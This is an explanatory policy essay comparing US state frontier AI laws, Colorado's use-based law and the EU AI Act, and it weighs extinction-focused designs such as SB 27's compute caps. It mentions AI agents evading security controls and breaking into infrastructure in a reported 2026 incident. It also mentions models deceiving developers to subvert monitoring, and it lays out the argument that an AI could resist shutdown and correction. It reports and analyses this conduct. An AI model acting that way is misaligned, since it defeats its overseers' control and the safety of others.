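# Should laws on catastrophic AI risk be designed around human extinction or around smaller, defined harms?

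## What counts as existential, catastrophic and existing harm

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models. A typical law requires a company to write and publish a plan for handling severe dangers and to report serious incidents to the authorities. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws since 2025, members of Congress have drafted a federal one, and the European Union regulates the same models through its AI Act. Many supporters of these laws fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, but the harm defined in the laws is far smaller. In California, it is an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does more than $1 billion of damage. Whether legislators should design these laws around extinction or around smaller harms is hard to state clearly, because people on all sides use "catastrophic"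 for anything from a bad train crash to human extinction.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An early and influential definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 paper *Existential Risks* applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord's shorter version, in his book *The Precipice*, is "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). Extinction is the obvious case under both definitions, but they also cover other permanent, drastic losses of potential. In Bostrom's examples, a conventional world war or a Nazi-style state that lasted ten years would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could eventually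 recover. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify without killing most of its subjects.

The exact meaning of "existential catastrophe" is still disputed. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, remarks that "it is not completely clear what this notion amounts to", and surveys the choices involved in defining it carefully. One is whether to judge an event by its outcome or by what one could expect at the time. Suppose an event leaves everyone alive but cuts humanity's chance of a good long future from 90 per cent to 10 per cent. Judged by expectations, this is already a catastrophe, but if outcomes are what count, nobody can tell for a very long time whether it was one, and it may turn out not to have been. For most purposes, the common core of the definitions is enough: an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of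 humanity's future prospects.

Global catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) sort risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly they affect them) and probability. Scope runs from personal through local and global to trans-generational, where the harm reaches everyone who might yet be born. Intensity runs from imperceptible through endurable to terminal. A car theft is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. The Spanish flu was global and, for humanity as a whole, endurable. A risk is globally catastrophic if it is at least global in scope and at least endurable in intensity, and existential risks are the most severe risks in this category.

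Bostrom and Cirkovic give rough figures for a global catastrophe. An event that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would count, while one that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, would not. They say they see no need yet for a precise cut-off between the two. Baum (2009), reviewing the book for *Risk Analysis*, took roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion as the definition itself, which is firmer than what the editors wrote. More recently, Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses a similar scale, giving "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophic harm and treating existential risk as a subset of it.

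### The smaller catastrophes of the statute book

American state laws use "catastrophic" for events much smaller than human extinction. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. New York's law, as published by the State Senate, uses the same casualty and dollar figures, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as "virtually identical" to the other two.

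These thresholds have varied across bills and companies. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, used the corresponding term "critical harm". Its text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), gives a figure of $500 million but doesn't say how many deaths or injuries count as "mass casualties". New York's bill began at 100 dead or seriously injured, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, and later came down to California's 50. Companies have also set thresholds. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, examines the 2023 safety policy of the AI company Anthropic, which defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. She objects that nobody had rigorously justified such thresholds, and that a company could argue for a higher death toll to place its own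 system in a safer class. The objection also applies to the statutes. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators give no reason for choosing 50.

Set side by side, the figures look like this.

| Source of the figure | People | Money | Multiple of California's 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | 1 |
| New York's bill, first version | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | $1 billion or more | 2 |
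| Anthropic's 2023 policy | thousands dead | hundreds of billions of dollars | roughly 100 |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, too small to count | 10,000 dead | $10 billion | 200 |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, large enough to count | 10 million dead | $10 trillion | 200,000 |
| Human extinction | about 8 billion dead | no meaningful figure | 160 million |

The academic threshold of 10 million deaths is 200,000 times the statutory threshold of 50, and the world's population is about 800 times larger than the academic threshold. The gap in money between the statutes and the academic literature is narrower, at a factor of 10,000. The casualty figures are not quite comparable, because the statutory one includes serious injuries, so an incident could meet it without any deaths.

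The earthquake in the fourth row shows how much the two vocabularies differ. It is too small to be a catastrophe for Bostrom and Cirkovic, yet its death toll is 200 times the Californian figure. The thresholds also imply different prices for a life. California's $1 billion for 50 casualties works out at $20 million each, while Bostrom and Cirkovic's $10 trillion for 10 million deaths comes to $1 million each. Neither ratio was probably intended.

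Some people also consider the last step on the scale much larger than three orders of magnitude. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than a lesser global one depends heavily on how much weight one gives to the lives of possible future people. Someone who gives those lives full weight will see a loss far greater than 8 billion deaths, while someone who counts only the living will not. Extinction also differs in practice, however one values future lives, because the survivors of a disaster that kills 50 people, or even 10 million, can learn from it and change the rules, and extinction leaves no survivors to do so.

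### Existing harms

AI systems already cause more ordinary harms, including fraud and harm to children. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lists bias, loss of privacy, surveillance and economic harm as social harms, alongside "catastrophic" ones such as help with large-scale terrorism. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) similarly lists misinformation, deepfakes and workforce disruption among "current, rapidly evolving risks".

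Werbach (2024), in *SB 1047*, illustrates the difference in practice with a drugstore that installs off-the-shelf facial recognition to catch shoplifters. The store need not worry that its software will help someone build a biological weapon, but it should take reasonable steps against discriminatory bias or face the consequences. Those steps would do nothing about mass harm from the most powerful models. Werbach thinks the law needs both kinds of rule. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue against treating only work on future catastrophes as AI safety.

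Existing harms are defined by happening now rather than by size, so they have no natural place on the numerical scale. Many are small in each instance but large in total. Suppose criminals use an AI system to cheat a million people out of $2,000 each. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the Californian figure, but a court might well refuse to call a million separate frauds a single incident. Harms that do not legally count as catastrophic can therefore cause larger losses than some that do.

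Loss of control means an AI system acting outside its developer's or user's control in ways they cannot readily stop. It does not belong on the scale either, because it is a cause of harm, and that harm can be of any size, from a few leaked files to human extinction.

### Rationale, trigger and duty

A law on catastrophic AI risk has a rationale (why legislators passed it), a trigger (the event or risk that makes it apply) and a duty (what it makes companies do). Much of the confusion about these laws comes from overlooking that the three can differ in scale. An invented example will show how much.

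Imagine that a state legislature passes a Large Models Act after its sponsors win the vote by warning that a future AI system could wipe out humanity. The Act requires a company to publish a risk management plan if its model poses a foreseeable risk of an incident costing $1 billion or more. Extinction is the rationale, the billion-dollar harm is the trigger, and publishing a plan is the duty. A company whose model could help an attacker black out a large city for a week, at a cost of $2 billion, must publish a plan, although nobody thinks the blackout would cause human extinction. A company whose model could do at most $300 million of damage does not have to publish one.

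The complaint that a law or its critics "conflate" existential and catastrophic risk could refer to any of several mistakes. An opponent who rejects the Large Models Act because they consider extinction science fiction confuses the Act's rationale with its trigger, since the blackout would be worth planning for even if extinction were impossible. A supporter who promises that the Act will save humanity confuses the rationale with the duty, which only requires the company to publish a document. Someone who believes that the Act forbids any model capable of a billion dollars of damage confuses the trigger with the duty. A reader who sees "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 and pictures 10 million dead overestimates how much harm the law's definition requires.

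These distinctions can blur. Judges often look to a statute's purpose when its words are unclear, so the rationale for a law can affect how they interpret its trigger. Legislators can also vote for the same text for different reasons, some fearing extinction and others the blackout. Still, each part can change without the others. If the imaginary legislature kept its billion-dollar trigger but replaced the published plan with a power to shut the model down, companies would face a much stricter law.

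The real laws have a separate test for which companies they cover. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. This cutoff is called the compute threshold. The number of operations is a rough stand-in for how capable the model will be, and a developer can work it out before training begins.

### From SB 1047 to the bills of December 2026

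State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, an AI bill, in California in February 2024, and the Assembly passed it that August by 41 votes to 9 (Fortune, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their cost and scale rather than by the risks of their use. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) notes that the bill had met strong resistance from Silicon Valley. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety law. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it on 19 December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, with effect from 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Illinois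 became the third state to enact such a law on 6 July 2026, and its law also takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Several loss-of-control incidents occurred in the summer of 2026. In one, involving the AI platform Hugging Face, hundreds of AI agents got round security controls and broke into outside infrastructure, according to the lawyer Goli Mahdavi in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 and Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27. Both bills are aimed in part at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with people less and less involved.

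## How laws against catastrophe differ from laws against existing harms

A law on AI can regulate developers, the companies that build a model, or deployers, the organisations that put it to use. Laws against catastrophe regulate almost only developers. Laws against existing harms start from a particular use, such as hiring or lending, and usually place duties on both groups. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) complains that calls for AI regulation conflate the development of AI with its use. He considers rules on domestic uses broadly feasible and already under way, but thinks traditional regulation is less able to control the development of more capable systems at the global frontier.

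The Colorado General Assembly has written the main American law on existing harms twice. The first version, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was due to start in February 2026, but legislators delayed it and then repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. Its narrower replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), should start on 1 January 2027, the same day as the New York and Illinois laws on catastrophic risk. A pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), though in July the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) still gave the January date.

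### Which companies the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed, would have covered only models that met the compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (adjusted it with additional data) would itself have counted as a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million.

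The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the 10<sup>26</sup> compute threshold, drops both cost tests and adds a revenue test. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Illinois uses the same two tests. New York at first defined large developers by computing power and then adopted California's revenue figure, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

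The change from cost to revenue matters most for well-funded start-ups. SB 1047 would have fully covered a laboratory that had raised $2 billion from investors, sold nothing yet, and spent $300 million on one training run. Under SB 53, the same laboratory would have to publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a safety framework. The clause that sets SB 53's civil penalty mentions only large developers, so the laboratory would not face that penalty if it failed to report an incident. New York's penalty clause has the same limit.

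Colorado's 2026 law applies regardless of computing power or revenue. It covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about someone's education, job, housing, finances, insurance, health care or essential government services. It can cover a crude scoring program that costs a few thousand dollars to build, but not the most powerful model in the world if a company uses it only to summarise documents for a human reader.

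### Which harms count

SB 1047 listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
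- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

SB 53 drops the open-ended fourth category of SB 1047 and lists only three kinds of incident. In these, a model gives expert-level help with one of the same weapons, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat the three almost word for word.

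The three laws that states have passed since SB 1047 drop most of its coverage of hackers. SB 1047 expressly covered a criminal who uses a model's step-by-step instructions to black out a city. The later laws seem to leave this case out, however large the damage, because a human is directing the attack and the model has neither helped with a listed weapon nor escaped anyone's control. SB 1047 also counted the losses from a "series of cyberattacks" together, while the later laws require a single incident.

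The three state laws set a lower threshold for reporting. A developer must report any "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. The term also covers cases where nobody is hurt but a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

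Colorado defines harm by its effect on one person, so rejecting a single tenant counts. An "adverse outcome" is a decision that denies someone an opportunity or service, materially reduces their access to it, or gives them much worse terms than similar people receive.

### When duties begin and what they require

SB 1047's duties would have started before training. A developer would first have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety framework, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had already downloaded. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests,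 and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Other duties would have continued for as long as the model was in use. A developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, send the attorney general an annual compliance statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers renting enough capacity to train a covered model and be able to shut off their access.

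SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, and how it secures unreleased models. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its own internal use of its models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 has no shutdown or audit requirement and does not ban the release of dangerous models.

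New York and Illinois have added to this model. Both shorten the ordinary reporting deadline to 72 hours, and both forbid a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a statement naming its owners and a contact for officials. New York requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk, while California requires it to describe how the company "approaches" each one. New York also lets an office within its financial regulator write further rules.

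Illinois goes furthest on outside checks. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor each year, which Levi and colleagues note is a first among the states. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, can see unredacted documents, and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance by a company whose published framework tolerates a great deal of danger. The Illinois Act also delays the duty to write a framework until 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

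All these laws apply to models still inside the laboratory, because a powerful model can do damage before anyone outside has access to it. Thieves might copy it, or it might get round the controls on its use inside the company. A hiring program harms applicants only once somebody uses it to choose between them, so Colorado's duties begin later. From 2027, the developer of a covered system must tell its business customers what the system is for, what kinds of data went into it and where it is known to fail. The customer must tell consumers that it uses the system, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, and give the person affected a chance to correct wrong data and obtain human review.

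### The standard of care and who can sue

SB 1047 and Colorado's 2024 law both required developers to take reasonable care, the ordinary test in negligence law, under which a court considers how a careful company would have acted in the same position. SB 1047 applied the test to unreasonable risks of critical harm. A court could consider how good the developer's safety framework was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Colorado applied the test to known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer that complied with the law's specific requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise.

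Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so its duty never took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that Colorado's 2026 law drops the duty of care and annual impact assessments, after critics argued that the obligations would stifle innovation. In both fields, legislators moved from a general duty of care towards specific duties to disclose.

SB 53's legislative findings mention developers "taking due care", but its operative clauses contain no general duty of care. A large developer breaks the law by failing to publish, failing to report, making misleading statements, or departing from its own framework. If a company promises to withhold any model that gives novices significant help with biological weapons and then releases such a model, the attorney general can seek a penalty. But a company that promises only to monitor biological misuse can release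 an equally dangerous model and still comply, as long as it monitors the model as promised. Supporters of the law can answer that publication exposes the weaker promise to investors, journalists and rival companies, and that this pressure is the purpose of a transparency law. Some New York legislators seem to doubt that the pressure is strong enough. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), introduced in May, would direct the state to set minimum standards for frameworks "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

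In California, New York, Illinois and Colorado, an injured member of the public cannot sue a company for breaking these laws. State attorneys general enforce both kinds of law, though other agencies handle a few tasks. The laws leave other legal claims intact, so a victim may still be able to sue for negligence or discrimination.

The penalties differ more. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones, but only where the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation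 and $3 million for later ones. New York's limits were ten times as high before the amendment.

Colorado's maximum penalty is much smaller than these sums, at $20,000 per violation, but a use-based law can produce many violations. If a court counted each of 1,000 applicants who received no explanation as a separate violation, the maximum would be $20 million, twenty times what California could seek from a frontier developer for failing to report a disaster.

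### Both designs in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both kinds of rule. One part of the Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. A company that sells a system for one of these uses must manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must put competent people in charge of it and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

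A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can add models below that threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

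The European definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if those effects can spread widely. It sets no minimum number of deaths. A regulator could in principle treat mass discrimination against job applicants by a general-purpose model as a systemic risk, but it would not count as a catastrophic risk in California, however many applicants were rejected. The two definitions may be closer in practice, because the European code of practice for general-purpose models concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

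The two parts also follow different timetables. The systemic-risk rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The main high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed to postpone them, and in May 2026 EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay the Act's implementation. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists that agreement among the pressures that led Colorado to rewrite its own law.

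| Law | What brings a company into scope | Main duties | Standard it must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million of training; or at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> and more than $10 million of fine-tuning | Security, shutdown, safety framework, annual audit, 72-hour incident reports | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk |
| SB 53 (in force) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published framework and risk summaries, 15-day incident reports | The developer's own framework |
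| RAISE Act as amended (from 2027) | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with 72-hour reports and a filed ownership statement | The developer's own framework |
| Illinois Act (from 2027) | As SB 53 | As New York; framework and annual audit from 2028 | The developer's own framework |
| Colorado 2024 (repealed) | Developing or using a high-risk system | Impact assessments, risk programme, notices | Reasonable care against discrimination |
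| Colorado 2026 (from 2027) | Developing or using a system that materially influences a consequential decision | Documentation, notices, correction of data, human review | The specific duties only |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (delayed) | Selling or using a system for a listed use | Risk management, data checks, documentation, human oversight | Detailed product requirements |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk (in force) | General-purpose model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designated by the Commission | Model testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |

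### A biased hiring tool

A software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a hospital group uses it to choose which nurses to interview. The program has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down people with gaps in their employment, most of whom are women who took time off to raise children. Over a year, it pushes 3,000 qualified women below the cut-off for an interview.

The catastrophic-risk laws do not protect these women, and SB 1047 would not have either. The program probably took a tiny fraction of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. If the software company had built it on top of a frontier model, neither that company nor the hospital group would be a frontier developer, because neither would have trained the underlying model. The company that did train it must plan for weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control, but not for unfair rankings. Even three million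 lost interviews would not count, because they are not deaths, serious injuries or damage to property.

Under Colorado's 2024 law, both the software company and the hospital group would have owed the applicants reasonable care. An employer would have needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment, repeated every year and within 90 days of any modification, according to HR Dive. A competent assessment would have included a comparison of the software's results for men and women, and would probably have revealed the problem.

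The 2026 law gives each applicant more information but is less likely to reveal the pattern. The hospital group must post a notice that it uses the program. Within 30 days of turning a nurse down, it must explain the program's role, and she may then ask the group to correct errors and to have a person reconsider her application "to the extent commercially reasonable". But her record is accurate, including the four years she spent out of work, and a reviewer who reads only her file may find the low score sensible. The bias is visible only across thousands of files, and the new law has dropped the assessment that would have required someone to look at them together.

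Ordinary employment law still forbids discrimination, and a rejected nurse might at least learn from the notice that software was involved, which could otherwise be very hard to find out. The European rules would come closer to preventing the harm because, once they apply, the seller of the program will have to examine its training data for bias before putting it on the market.

### A model that helps someone make a pathogen

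Suppose a large developer releases a general-purpose chatbot, and a man with some laboratory training uses it to produce a dangerous virus. Over several weeks, the chatbot diagnoses his failed experiments and suggests corrections. He releases the virus in an airport, and 400 people die.

Colorado's law does not apply here because nobody has made a decision about anyone's job, loan or housing. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not apply either, because the developer sold the chatbot for general purposes. The Act's systemic-risk rules do apply, and would have required the developer to look for this danger and reduce it.

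SB 1047 was written with such cases in mind. It would have required the developer to assess, before release, whether the chatbot could materially enable a biological attack, and to take reasonable care over safeguards. It would have prohibited the release if an unreasonable risk remained. Much would have depended on an exception for information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain elsewhere. The developer would argue that every fact the chatbot supplied is in some textbook. The attorney general would reply that the chatbot identified which step went wrong in a man's failed experiments, which a textbook can't do. SB 53 has a similar exception, for information publicly available "in a substantially similar form", so the same argument would arise under it.

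SB 53 would also have required the developer to publish how it assesses biological risk and what its assessment of this chatbot found. If the developer had broken a promise in its framework or misled the public about the danger, it could have faced a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it had kept its promises but they were weak, it would have broken no rule by releasing the chatbot. After the attack, it would have had to file an incident report.

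Suppose instead that the virus spreads poorly and kills 30 people. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what was foreseeable, so the developer still had to plan for an attack that could kill more than 50. It is less clear whether the developer must report the 30 deaths. The law requires a report of "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and lawyers could argue over whether a foreseeable risk of mass death has materialised when fewer than 50 people die.

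Suppose instead that the police arrest the man the day before he plans to release the virus. Nobody has been hurt, nobody has stolen the model, and the model has not escaped control or deceived its developer. The attempt therefore appears to fall outside every category of critical safety incident in SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, although few events would be more useful to a regulator assessing the chatbot's dangers. SB 1047 would probably have covered the failed plot, because it defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in certain ways, including unauthorised use of the model to enable such harm.

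Finally, suppose the man uses a specialised biology model, trained on genetic sequences with a hundredth of the computing power in the American thresholds. None of the four American texts on catastrophic risk covers it. SB 53 and its successors would exclude it even if it used enough computing power to pass those thresholds, because they apply only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use. SB 1047 had no such condition and would have covered a specialised model that passed its compute and cost thresholds. The European Commission can designate smaller models as systemic risks, but only if they are general-purpose.

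## The case for designing around extinction and loss of control

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not limit how powerful a model a company may train, or how soon it may use that model to design the next one. To people who fear that AI could cause human extinction, this is the laws' main failing. Put as strongly as possible, their case for a different kind of law runs as follows:

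1. Extinction is final. Nobody survives to receive compensation or to learn from the mistake.
2. Preventing it takes limits on training, on automated AI research and on the use of new models inside the company. Such limits differ in kind from plans and reports.
3. Legislators who aim at smaller harms will leave these limits out, because smaller harms do not seem to call for them.
4. A law meant to prevent extinction must therefore name extinction, or the permanent loss of control that could lead to it.

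### Who makes the argument

The most drastic proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned for two decades about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, outlines a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and require supervision of many smaller runs. It would also restrict some research on algorithms, since better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, similarly calls on governments to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, partly by prohibiting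 AI systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, urges people who believe that AI could kill everyone to tell politicians so plainly. In his experience, listeners take the danger more seriously when speakers treat it as an ordinary concern than when they seem embarrassed by it. Surveys can test this claim about persuasion, but it does not settle what a statute should contain, since a senator who talks about extinction could still write a bill about computing power.

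Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges countries to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing action against irreversible harm, and on the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people as well as not to kill them. They criticise the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI for not confronting extinction directly. They concede that lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires, and the United States has long resisted treating it as binding law. Even if the duty exists, national governments can choose how to fulfil it, and a country might do so with a law that never mentions extinction.

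### Why reports might come too late

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning behind the fear of losing control of AI. It is hard to specify exactly what an AI system should aim for. Whatever its aim, the system will probably find it useful to stay switched on and acquire resources. If it can also improve itself, and each improvement makes the next easier, it may quickly overtake human intelligence. By the time people notice that its aims are wrong and try to correct them, the system may be able to anticipate and defeat the attempt.

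Every step is open to dispute, but anyone who accepts them all will want to intervene before the rapid improvement begins. The improvement would probably begin inside a company, with a model that no customer has seen. SB 53 normally requires developers to submit summaries of internal risks every three months, so a summary could easily come too late. Suppose that AI agents take over most of a developer's research two weeks after it files a summary, and that ten weeks later they have produced a system its staff cannot control. The next summary would not yet be due, so the developer would have complied with the reporting schedule, but even an official who read every document on the day it arrived would not have found out in time.

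### How SB 27 would slow AI research

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would put limits of this kind into California law. Its author, Senator Josh Becker, fears an explosive growth in capabilities that "would blow through our ability to control it" (Focal News, *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills*, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but they are open about the bill's weaknesses.

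The limits would apply to "very large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year, counting both computing and pay. Becker expects the bill to cover the five fastest-moving laboratories, which he did not name, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill has four main parts:

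- **Monthly reports.** Each developer would publish what its models can do, how it divides its computing power between research, customers and risk mitigation, and how much its employees think AI speeds up their work.
- **A cap on research computing.** From 1 April 2027, only a set percentage of a developer's computing power could go to frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research.
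- **A delay before internal use.** From the same date, a developer would have to wait for a set period before using a new model to automate its own AI research.
- **A minimum share for safety.** From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could require developers to devote some of their computing power to reducing risk.

The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the delay blank, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer has 100,000 identical chips, the legislature sets the cap at 40 per cent, and the emergency office sets the safety minimum at 10 per cent.

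| Chips used for | Before the law | Under the law, same chips | Under the law, half as many chips again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 60,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Customers | 35,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 |
| Risk mitigation | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |

At first, the company moves a third of its research chips to customers and safety work. But the cap is a share of its total chips, so it can restore research to its old level by buying another 50,000 chips and using them all for other purposes. After that, its research can grow as fast as its total stock of chips. The cap also affects companies unequally. A laboratory with few customers that used 90 per cent of its chips for research would have to give up more than half of that research, unless it found other work for the chips. In *RTFB*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that an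 OpenAI employee who writes as Roon has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its share-based cap, though Roon supports other parts of the bill.

Suppose the delay lasts 90 days and a developer finishes a model on 1 May. The company may immediately sell the model, test it, train it further and use it for safety and security, but its researchers may not use it to speed up their own work until 30 July. The period runs from the last change to the model, so an adjustment on 1 July would extend the wait to 29 September. Until then, the researchers have to work with older models. If AI ever does most of the research, such delays would add up, because every generation of models would have to wait before helping to build the next.

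Lifland and colleagues object mainly that both limits ignore models trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model just under that line can probably outperform the older, larger models still available under a delay of several months. A company could therefore use the small new model for its research, and the law would barely slow it down. They also worry that start-ups could use a big developer's newest model for AI research with no delay and no cap, and that the developer would then get the results. The bill counts computing power in operations and lets each company choose how to measure them, which would make it easier for a company with many types of chip to report a low research share.

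Independent checks of the monthly reports would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Until then, the state would depend largely on the companies' own figures. The attorney general could seek court orders and, for each day of a violation, a fine of $1 million or a percentage of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves that percentage blank too. At 1 per cent, a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $500 million a day.

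### SB 11 and two bills in Congress

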